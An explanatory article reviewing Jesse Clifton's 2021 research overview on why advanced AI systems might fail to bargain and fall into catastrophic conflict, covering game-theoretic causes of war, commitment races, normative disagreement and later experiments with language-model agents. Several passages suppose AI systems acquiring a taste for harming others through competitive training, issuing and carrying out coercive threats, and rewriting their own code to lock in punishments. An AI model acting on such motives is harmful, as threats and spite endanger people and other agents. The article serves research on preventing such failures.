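# Jesse Clifton's "CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems" (2021): why AI systems might fail to bargain, and what could help

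## What did the post argue, and why would capable AIs fight at all?

"CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems" is a research overview that Jesse Clifton published in March 2021 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that aims to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale) from advanced AI. Multi-agent systems are settings in which several decision-makers affect one another's results. The post focuses on powerful AI systems with different goals. Clifton argues that such systems could end up in catastrophic conflict even if they are very intelligent, and even if each is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the person or organisation behind it wants.

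When the post appeared, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was still a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation; it became an independent British charity at the end of that year. According to its *About us* page, CLR's main ethical concern is involuntary suffering in humans, other animals and possibly future artificial minds, and it believes that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. This helps explain why it studies conflict between AI systems. An AI system indifferent to people might kill them without having any reason to make them suffer, but a conflict could give it one, because an effective threat targets whatever the other side most wants to avoid.

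The post reports progress on CLR's research agenda, which Clifton (2020) had set out fourteen months earlier in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI powerful enough to change the long-run course of civilisation, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agenda has four parts. In the first, on strategy and governance, Clifton asks how many actors will hold power when TAI arrives and which policies would make conflict between them less likely. The second, on credibility and bargaining, covers how AI systems could make believable promises and threats, and how they could settle disputes without destruction. The third, on present-day AI, covers machine-learning experiments on cooperation and the behaviour of people who supervise AI systems or bargain with them. The fourth, on the foundations of rational agency,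 covers decision theory for agents with limited computing power and for agents whose choices are correlated although neither causes the other.

### Chicken and the waste of fighting

An AI agent acts for a principal, which is the person, company or state it works for. Game theory models how such agents interact by listing each player's possible strategies and the payoffs from each combination. One of the agenda's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must either swerve or keep driving.

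| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If player 2 dares, player 1 should swerve, which loses 1 instead of 10. If player 2 swerves, player 1 does better to dare. So there are two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, daring one time in ten. At that rate, swerving and daring both have an average payoff of −0.1, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The cars then collide in one game out of a hundred.

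An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. In Chicken, only the crash is not Pareto-optimal, since both players prefer every other outcome to it. War is not Pareto-optimal either, which makes it puzzling. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war, and both know the first state would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first state and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. Any division that gives the first state between 40 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as war. If the territory is indivisible, they can draw lots for it at odds of 60 to 40. Clifton takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Powell and illustrates it with a war simulator that both sides trust. If the parties agree on the odds and can keep their word, there is always an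 agreement that both prefer to fighting.

### Five causes of conflict

Clifton's post explains conflict as a result of those conditions failing. One cause is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and its own resolve, meaning how much it would sacrifice to win. If each state in the example believes that it would win with probability 0.8, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. Neither can trust what the other says about its strength, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is. An agent may even start a destructive fight to prove its resolve, because an agent that was bluffing would not accept the losses.

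*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report with Clifton among its 44 authors, describes the same problem as a trade-off. An agent that does not know the other's limits must weigh the gain from demanding more against the risk of a refusal, and will sometimes demand too much. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that general progress in AI may not remove this problem, because it comes from the agents' incentives.

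Agents that agree about the odds can still fight if one of them cannot commit to a deal. The post's example is the Peloponnesian War, in which, on one reading, Sparta attacked to forestall the growing power of Athens. Athens could promise to keep to its present share, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Using the numbers above, suppose a state can get 40 by fighting today but expects its chance of winning to drop to 0.2 next year. A war next year would be worth nothing to it (20 − 20), so its rival could then offer it next to nothing, and it does better to attack now.

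Other fights start when an agent misreads a rival's action. Rivals often cooperate because each expects the other to punish violations, but when observations are noisy, an agent will sometimes punish a violation that never happened. Clifton mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An agent that ignored all doubtful evidence would avoid this danger, but it would encourage its rivals to cheat whenever there was room for doubt.

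The game of Chicken illustrates incompatible commitments. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, even though either plan would have worked against a driver who could still steer. AI agents or their overseers could make binding demands and threats in the same way, and each would have a reason to commit first. This situation is known as a commitment race.

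The remaining cause is motivation. An agent may have no interest in finding a deal that benefits both sides, or it may want to harm the other agent as an end in itself.

Private information, weak commitment and misread actions can lead even highly intelligent agents to fight. This fighting can occur in equilibrium, where no party could have done better by changing only its own strategy, so being rational in the game-theoretic sense doesn't prevent it. Incompatible commitments work differently, because two agents may each play a sound strategy but take it from different equilibria (discussed in the next section).

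Alignment does not remove these four causes either, because none of them requires an AI system to disobey its principal. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published the same month as the post by Clifton's colleague Stefan Torges, compares the situation to the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments shared broad human values, in the sense that both would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to causing one. Torges adds that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would not have guaranteed a peaceful end. He grants that alignment would be enough if the two systems had identical goals and both knew it, but that seems unlikely with several competing developers or states.

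The agenda also raises the possibility that TAI systems may be better than humans at making credible commitments and modelling one another. Hammond and colleagues point out that software, unlike a government, can let another agent inspect its code, and might reveal private information on the condition that the other side does not exploit it. These tools would ease both the Spartan problem and the problem of bluffing. But an agent that can commit to a treaty can also commit to a threat. Transparency can encourage such commitments, since a driver playing chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Better commitment technology could therefore remove one of the five causes while making another worse.

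### Where a wish to harm could come from

A desire to harm others is the only item on the list that would count as a failure of alignment. It may also seem the least likely, since no developer would want such a system. Clifton's post looks to human evolution because some people seem to value harming others under some conditions, and it lists four explanations for how the trait could have been advantageous.

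- Punishment: an agent that values harming those who depart from its preferred outcome will punish them reliably, which gives others a reason to fall in line.
- Signalling: a taste for harm shows that its owner will bear costs to win a dispute, so rivals back down sooner.
- Relative advantage: natural selection rewards doing better than competitors, so harming the individuals least related to oneself can pay even when it brings no direct gain.
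- Group benefits: groups whose members harm outsiders may displace groups whose members do not.

Clifton suggests that some ways of training AI exert similar pressures, and worries most about multi-agent autocurricula, in which agents learn by competing with one another and so keep setting each other harder problems. Hammond and colleagues share the concern, especially where developers select systems by how well they do relative to others. In a constant-sum game, for example, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so helping oneself and hurting the opponent earn the same reward. The training signal therefore doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

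There is little evidence on whether real AI systems pick up the wrong motive. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who let populations of language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations and pass on successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating at rates of about 80 to 90 per cent, those of OpenAI's GPT-4 started near 70 per cent and declined, and those of Google's Gemini often fell below 60 per cent. Those models are now old, and a decline in cooperation does not amount to spite. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported that it had tested more directly whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful in other settings, but it had not yet published the results. Most grudges are small, and the post leaves open how an AI system would acquire a preference for harm that led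 to suffering on a vast scale.

### The case for making it a priority

Clifton assumes, without estimating the probability, that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to concern longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, and notes that some very smart people disagree. On that assumption, Clifton makes a case based on importance, tractability and neglectedness, the criteria effective altruists commonly use to compare problems.

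The importance of the work depends partly on one's ethics. Conflict is a high priority for people who care above all about preventing suffering, because it is among the most plausible causes of astronomical amounts of suffering. People with other priorities also have reason to care, because a war between powerful AI systems could destroy humanity, make other disasters more likely, or use up resources that civilisation needs to reach its potential. Clifton concedes that the case is clearer on the suffering-focused view.

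On tractability, the post argues that preventing only the catastrophic conflicts should be easier than preventing them and also getting everything else people want from AI. It gives two reasons for doubt. First, even if conflict is a smaller problem within alignment and cooperation, working on those larger problems may be the best way to make progress on it. Second, stopping AI systems from fighting after alignment has failed may be harder than making that failure less likely. Clifton doesn't rebut either doubt, but replies that hardly anyone has explored the direct approach, so trying it would teach a good deal whatever the result. That is a reasonable argument for a small research group to start, but a weaker one for moving many people away from alignment.

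Clifton wrote that very little technical work outside CLR aimed to prevent either the kinds of misalignment that would cause great suffering or cooperation failures between aligned systems, although interest in the latter was growing. Four years later, Hammond and colleagues still called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They wrote that the vast majority of safety research dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human in mind, and that, to their knowledge, developers ran security tests on state-of-the-art models only one at a time. They attributed the neglect partly to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems at the time, and partly to researchers not having solved even the simpler problem of making one system safe.

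This supports the claim about cooperation failures, with some reservations. Clifton helped to organise the report, so it is not an independent check. Its subject is also much wider than conflict, and includes unwanted collusion between AI systems and cascading errors in networks of agents. Its authors include people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and more than a dozen universities, which suggests that the field had grown since 2021. The report offers little evidence for or against the other half of the claim, about misalignment that leads to suffering.

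Clifton later came to doubt that anyone can know whether interfering with the five causes of conflict does good, though this doubt doesn't challenge the causes themselves. When he stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025, he explained in the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) announcement that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risk, meaning that nobody can tell whether such efforts lower or raise expected total suffering. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. The incoming leaders agreed that it is hard to act reliably against such unlikely outcomes, but thought the work should continue.

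### Could the problem wait for more capable AI?

Clifton agrees with much of the case for leaving this problem until later. People with aligned and highly intelligent AI assistants would be far better placed than people in 2021 to design systems that cooperate, and superintelligent systems may be good at cooperating anyway. On this view, the priority now is to align the first assistants. Clifton accepts that very capable agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. The post still gives five reasons not to wait, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

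One of them depends on alignment failing. If it fails early, nobody will ever have trustworthy assistants to hand the problem to, and it would then matter a great deal whether the misaligned systems made threats or wanted others to suffer.

Two more depend on fast development. Developers under competitive pressure may jump straight to a highly general system instead of first building a series of limited helpers, so humans would have to do most of the work on cooperation problems. Or developers may build the helpers, but the world may change so quickly that the helpers have little time to solve cooperation problems before they face them.

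The other two reasons hold even if alignment succeeds and progress is slow. Aligned early systems would themselves have to bargain over the design of their successors, so people need to understand bargaining well enough to avoid building in habits that would make those negotiations fail. Knowing the limits of cooperation would also help with planning, for example in judging how much value a world with many powerful AI systems would lose to failed deals. This last reason supports research more than any particular change to AI systems, so a reader who expects slow progress and successful alignment is left mainly with the worry about built-in habits.

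Torges gives a stronger version of that worry. Suppose two advanced systems notice that they judge fairness by different rules, and try to agree on a common one. Any rule they pick will favour one of them, so they have to bargain over the rule. Looking for another rule to settle that dispute raises the same problem, so there are, in his phrase, "incompatibility problems all the way down". Greater intelligence does not obviously end the regress. Torges takes seriously the possibility that most advanced agents would be reasonable enough to agree on a standard through discussion, but he sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasonableness. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to diminish as capabilities improve, but think greater capability may make outcomes worse between agents with different goals.

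Independent development adds to the danger, because each system learns to work with the partners it meets in training. Torges offers a human parallel from the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Average offers by Western students usually lay between 42 and 48 per cent, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57. In a simple experiment with AI, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This is evidence that separate training can produce clashing conventions, but not evidence about hostile bargaining, because the two models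 shared a goal. They also belonged to an older generation of AI.

Torges concludes that developers are better placed than their successors to prevent such clashes. Developers do not know which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to quarrel over, and they can all see the value of avoiding catastrophe. Most people also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which makes them keener to rule out disaster than to hold out for the best terms. This advantage should shrink as developers learn how their systems bargain and who would win under each proposal, because they would then be more like the far-sighted successors that Torges worries about.

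Developers could coordinate by building one system together or by building separate systems with compatible features, for instance by agreeing on rewards or training environments. Torges prefers a joint system, which would leave no separate AIs to bargain, though its builders would have to settle how it should serve them when they disagree. He suspects that developers will lean towards compatible systems, because merging two organisations is costly and developers would have little reason to break an agreement on standards.

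He does not think either result is assured. In his simple model, a developer that sees what the leader has chosen will adapt to it, since a mismatch hurts both. But in a close race, each may lock in its design before seeing the other's, and a long series of releases gives each a reason to hold out for the standard it prefers. Coordination is most likely when one developer is well ahead, but then the leader may become so dominant that it has no serious rival to bargain with.

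## Why can two cooperative agents fail to settle on the same deal?

In the game of Chicken, both drivers can follow a sound plan and still crash if their plans belong to different equilibria. This is the equilibrium selection problem. Clifton published a model in 2020 in which the problem arises between AI developers, and the 2021 post builds on that model.

In the model, each principal simultaneously deploys one AI agent, which acts for the principal from then on. The principal's only choice is the agent's learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. The principal's payoff is its reward over the long run. Clifton assumes that this reward captures exactly what the principal wants, so any failure in the model is a failure of coordination rather than alignment.

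Clifton wants the algorithms to produce an outcome that every principal can accept as fair. He represents fairness with a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all players together, for example by adding up their payoffs. He also wants the algorithms to form an equilibrium, so that no principal gains by deploying a different one. But many combinations of algorithms can meet both conditions, even for a single welfare function. If two principals pick their algorithms from different combinations, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

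### Two fair ways to play Chicken

Clifton's example is a lopsided game of Chicken that two agents repeat forever. If both dare, they crash. When player 1 swerves and player 2 dares, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. When player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1.

Player 1 can guarantee at least −1.5 per round by always swerving, and player 2 can guarantee at least −1 the same way. According to the folk theorems of game theory, any achievable pair of long-run average payoffs above those two figures can be an equilibrium. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages, and each threatens to punish any departure from it for many rounds.

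Taking turns to dare is one such sequence. It gives player 1 an average of (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75 and player 2 an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. In another sequence, player 2 dares twelve times for every seven times player 1 does, and both get the same payoff. Over those 19 rounds, player 1 gets 7 × 5 − 12 × 1.5 = 17 and player 2 gets 12 × 2 − 7 × 1 = 17, or about 0.9 each per round. Player 2 might hold out for even more, because it can do more damage to player 1 than player 1 can do to it.

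Suppose one developer trains player 1 to take turns and another trains player 2 to equalise payoffs. Over 38 rounds, player 1 expects to dare in 19 and player 2 in 24. That makes 43 dares in 38 rounds, so they must both dare, and crash, at least five times. They would probably do much worse, since each would see the first crash as a violation and start to punish it. Yet each agent would have cooperated perfectly if its developer had tested it against a copy of itself. Clifton concludes that nobody can judge whether an agent is safe without knowing how the other agents work.

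The developers could avoid this by agreeing on a sequence beforehand, and both have a reason to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that principals who could agree on everything might as well deploy one agent between them. He thought the real difficulty was simply that an agent's best action depends on who its partner is, which it may not know. Clifton allows for partial agreement, in which principals who build their agents separately could still settle on a bargaining procedure for the encounters with the highest stakes.

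### Disagreement about what is fair

Agreeing on a procedure is harder when the principals have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, 2021) studies this problem and is the published version of a working paper described in the 2021 post. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently (the post calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem). Normative disagreement arises when agents use different welfare functions to choose among those equilibria.

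Their simplest case is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lowest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
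| A fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A principal who wants the largest total payoff will favour Bach, and one who cares most about the worst-off player will favour Stravinsky. One who wants the largest product of the two payoffs, a measure proposed by the mathematician John Nash, will favour the coin toss. All three rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the score.

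Impartial rules sometimes agree. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, every impartial rule would select a fair coin toss. They can also exclude bad proposals. In a game with equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), none would select the second. They can conflict only when the game is asymmetric and reasonable principles support more than one outcome, which is probably true of most real negotiations.

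### What happened when separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on small agents that learned by playing games. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The other two games, the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coin Game, are bargaining problems. The modified Coin Game has shared coins, which the agents can collect only together, and private coins, which only one of them can collect. Always taking the shared coins gives the largest total but benefits one player more. An agent that dislikes inequality would let the other player take a private coin now and then.

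The researchers used two learning methods known to produce cooperation. Under LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent accounts for how changing its own strategy will affect what the other agent learns next. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one strategy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and the agent switches to the punishment strategy when it detects cheating.

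They then compared self-play, in which agents from the same training run play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate runs do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, cooperation fell slightly in cross-play when the agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. In the overview, Clifton calls LOLA's failure in Bach or Stravinsky unsurprising. Nothing in the method favours one concert over the other, so separate runs settle on different ones.

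The experiments show what normative disagreement does to agents more clearly than how often it would arise. According to the appendix, some tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the sum of payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them made the comparison cleaner, but their behaviour suggests that developers who agree on a welfare function could still end up with incompatible agents. The appendix also reports that nearly all the LOLA agents in the modified Coin Game reached fairly equal outcomes without instruction, so they had little to disagree about. The worst failures in that game came from tit-for-tat agents that the experimenters had given conflicting rules.

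### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, a strategy that can follow different norms in different circumstances. They gave the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. When the other player does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether a different welfare function would explain it. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating.

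The table gives the scores in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means complete failure to cooperate, and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two rules.

| | Player 2 accepts only the largest sum | Player 2 accepts only the more equal outcome | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the largest sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1 accepts only the more equal outcome** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
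| **Player 1 accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The only pairing that fails badly is two rigid agents who each follow the fairness rule that favors them, which scores 0.12. When they swap rules, they score 0.92, probably because each is then willing to accept what the other thinks fair. Disagreement about fairness is dangerous mainly when each side's principle also serves its own interest. Flexibility on either side recovers most of the loss, raising the score to 0.69 if player 2 is flexible and to 0.91 if player 1 is.

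But when a flexible agent meets a rigid one, they always settle on the rigid agent's favourite deal. Each developer therefore wants the other's agent to be the flexible one, which puts the developers in a game of Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully escape this tradeoff, and the concert game shows why. Suppose player 2 follows an equilibrium strategy for Stravinsky, where each player gets 2. Player 1 cannot get more than 2 by insisting on Bach, because otherwise it would do so and Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, player 2 cannot get more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky against an equilibrium strategy for Bach. So when both insist, they get at most 2 and 1. Compared with either concert, one player is worse off and the other is no better off. An agent that yields to avoid this loss gives its opponent a reason to be stubborn. The argument holds even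 if the agents can talk.

The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules by hand. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) proposed a scheme for agents that keep learning after deployment. Their principals agree on a welfare function and a method of learning to maximise it, and each agent punishes the other if a statistical test suggests that the other is learning something else. Clifton wrote in the 2021 post that he did not think the algorithm was very applicable to the real world, and that it was valuable for illustrating the strategic problems and giving the two researchers practice.

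### Language models in similar games

All these agents learned a single small game from scratch. In the 2021 Alignment Newsletter issue that summarised Clifton's post, Shah questioned whether this kind of training, called multi-agent reinforcement learning, was the best way to make AI systems cooperate with each other. He was responding to a related article by Allan Dafoe and others, whose case for it he found "plausible but not obvious". He suggested that training a large language model on text and then using human judgments to make it cooperative might work better. Most AI agents now start from language models, so it matters whether they also fail to settle on the same deal.

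*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 failed to coordinate when it played Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly. It chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people usually learn to take turns. It coordinated much better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. However, GPT-4 is several generations old.

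Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash on a harder task. Two agents had private projects that needed materials from a common pool. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the supply, both got nothing. In the most competitive version, the best joint plan was worth half of what the two could have earned if they hadn't had to compete for materials. The researchers kept only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

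When copies of the same model played the competitive version, they avoided over-ordering in 69.5 per cent of rounds if they could talk, compared with 21.8 per cent if they could not. Talking also raised their joint reward from 18 to 63 per cent of the maximum. But in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick coordinated slightly less well over a repeated game of this kind when it could exchange messages, although the experiment used few runs.

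Yao and colleagues also found that in the competitive version, different models usually did better together than copies of the same model. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the maximum, while two Sonnets earned 63.7 per cent and two GPT-5 minis 68.2 per cent. Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games showed the reverse pattern, but the two results are compatible because nobody had trained Yao and colleagues' language models to follow conflicting rules, and the models had probably all learned about fairness from similar human writing. They often failed because they stuck to an early proposal, lost track of what they had agreed, or split materials equally when another division would have earned more. Separate development did not cause a clash here, but the study leaves open what would happen if developers trained their models to bargain hard for their own customers.

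*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games, supports the distinction between cooperating and bargaining. Rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, but the more cooperative models did not ask for less in bargaining games. Among the models tested against one another, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the stakes. Most such demands are compatible, which suggests that the models treat an even split as the natural limit. That is reassuring for symmetric disputes, but an even split is much less obvious when the two sides value the options differently.

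### Commitment races

Even agents that can talk might commit themselves before they discover and resolve a clash of principles. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) explains why in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect.

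Such an agent can be worse off for knowing about the other's commitments. In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver notices and can still swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments, and wants the other to learn of its commitments before committing. The relevant order is the one in which each agent learns things, which may differ from the order in which they happen.

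Both agents would do better if they studied the situation before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of both sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions agree in the concert game above but differ in many others. When the systems meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

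Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to this than people, since a program can make a lasting commitment by changing its own code and may have less reason to fear retaliation. He is not certain it would be a serious problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would have the second agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing to the demand, however early it does so. Most deals still go through, but the method does not remove honest disagreement. An agent that sincerely believes it deserves $6 will keep asking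 for it, and about one deal in six will fail.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope. He worried that developers might build exploitable agents instead, because the standard theories of rational choice describe agents of that kind. An AI system might also pick up exploitable habits early in its development and make binding commitments before it knew better. He was still fairly optimistic, since real agents are likely to develop defences against exploitation as people do, and bullying stops being worthwhile when enough potential victims resist it.

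Others in the discussion were less confident. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory of decision, and doubted that a good solution existed even in principle. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not resolve a basic structural issue. A researcher who studies ways to limit the damage when bargaining fails (safe Pareto improvements) pointed out that bullies can use the same reasoning as their victims. An agent that has bound itself to a high demand, hoping to meet someone who yields, will carry out its threat even against someone who never yields.

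*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a solution for superintelligent AI (ASI). Such systems might learn about each other by simulation, so an agent could take as long as it needed to commit, provided it did not simulate its rival first. It should also commit to punishments that grow with the size of the conflict. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Each side's final share x satisfies x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so both end up with 47 per cent. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie but avoid a war.

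Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made itself completely rigid without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because an exception the opponent did not know about cannot have caused it to become rigid. But if agents reason this way, an opponent benefits from making itself rigid without that knowledge after all, and the race may start again. The author still thought that graduated punishment could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster, as long as each side guessed fairly accurately what the other would claim.

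## What happens when agents hold different beliefs about each other?

Two agents may agree on what is fair and still fail to reach a deal, because each must also judge things about the other that it cannot observe, such as whether a threat is a bluff. Each agent's judgment starts from its priors, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Clifton's 2020 model of competing developers includes a prior selection problem as well as the equilibrium selection problem. Agents may start with different priors about each other's private information, which can lead to a fight that both wanted to avoid.

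Game theorists usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. Their standard tool for games with private information is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player has a type, which stands for whatever it alone knows, and all players share one prior over the possible types. In equilibrium, each player's strategy does best on average, given its own type and the other players' strategies. Clifton allows that a common prior may be useful in economic models, but does not expect one among AI agents built by separate developers.

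A developer may be able to partly select an AI system's prior, even though people cannot simply decide what to believe. The system's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, so they depend partly on how the developer trained it, and many different priors may be reasonable.

### A threat that both sides regret

In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources from a target and threatens to do something dire if the target refuses. Some threateners are committed to carrying out the threat and others are bluffing, and the target does not know which kind it faces. Suppose the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threatener acted. Let r be the first loss divided by the second, here 0.2. The target expects to lose less by giving in only if it thinks the probability of a real commitment is greater than r. If it thinks the probability is 0.1, its expected loss from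 refusing is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so it refuses.

A threatener that can commit wants to do so only if the target will give in, because carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both. So it has to guess the target's probability. If it guesses 0.3, it thinks the target expects to lose 3 by refusing and will give in to lose only 2. So it commits, but the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

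| Threatener's guess at the target's probability | Target's actual probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The target refuses and the threatener acts |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The target gives in |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No threat |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | No threat, though it would have worked |

The threatener knows that its commitment is real and is mistaken only about what the target believes. It misses an opportunity if it underestimates the target's fear, but overestimating that fear leads to disaster.

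With a common prior, both sides use the same probability. If it is above r, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. If it is below r, the threatener makes no threat. In both cases, nobody carries out a threat. This result also depends on both sides knowing r. A threatener that had to guess the target's losses could misjudge them even with a common prior, which is the ordinary way private information leads to war.

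Developers could guarantee a common prior by building agents that always draw the same probabilities from public information. If that is unrealistic, Clifton would again settle for a method agreed on for high-stakes encounters. If the method averaged the probabilities the agents reported, they would have an incentive to lie. In the example, honest reports of 0.3 and 0.1 average exactly 0.2, so the target could escape the threat by reporting 0.05. Clifton proposes that developers instead agree on a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a probability fits the data both agents have seen. The agents would adopt the probability with the lowest score. Clifton leaves open how the agents would decide when to use this method, but speculates that a threatener who saw a serious risk of a mismatch might prefer it.

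### Why more data may not help

When two explanations fit the data equally well, a loss function gives no basis for choosing between them. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton shows how this can happen in the ultimatum game, where a proposer makes an offer and a responder accepts or rejects it.

Suppose a responder regards any offer below 0.4 of the sum as unfair. It may reject such offers because it dislikes unfairness and because rejecting them builds a reputation that will bring better offers later. Clifton measures the first motive with a number F and the second with a number I. Accepting an unfair offer s gives the responder s − F, and rejecting it gives I, so the responder accepts only if s is greater than F + I. If F + I is 0.2, the responder rejects every offer below 0.2, whether F is 0.15 and I is 0.05 or the other way round. A proposer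 couldn't tell these two cases apart by watching such games, however many it saw.

The difference matters when the proposer and responder play a game that both know is the last. Reputation no longer matters then, so the responder accepts anything above F. Suppose F is really 0.15, but the proposer is 90 per cent confident that it is 0.05. If the proposer offers just over 0.15, the responder will certainly accept, and the proposer keeps about 0.85. If it offers just over 0.05, it expects to keep about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average. So it makes the lower offer, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

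Clifton admits choosing a prior that favours the wrong explanation, and even then the low offer is only slightly better than the safe one. A proposer that gave each explanation a 50 per cent chance would clearly prefer the safe offer, because the low offer would be worth only 0.475. The proposer has to be at least 89.5 per cent sure before the low offer is the better choice. If a refusal also destroyed ten times the sum at stake, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure. High stakes should therefore make a careful agent more cautious. The danger comes mainly from agents that give almost no weight to a plausible explanation, or that cannot reason about enough explanations at once. To address both faults, Clifton suggests that developers choose priors carefully and make sure that agents can weigh many models that fit the data equally well.

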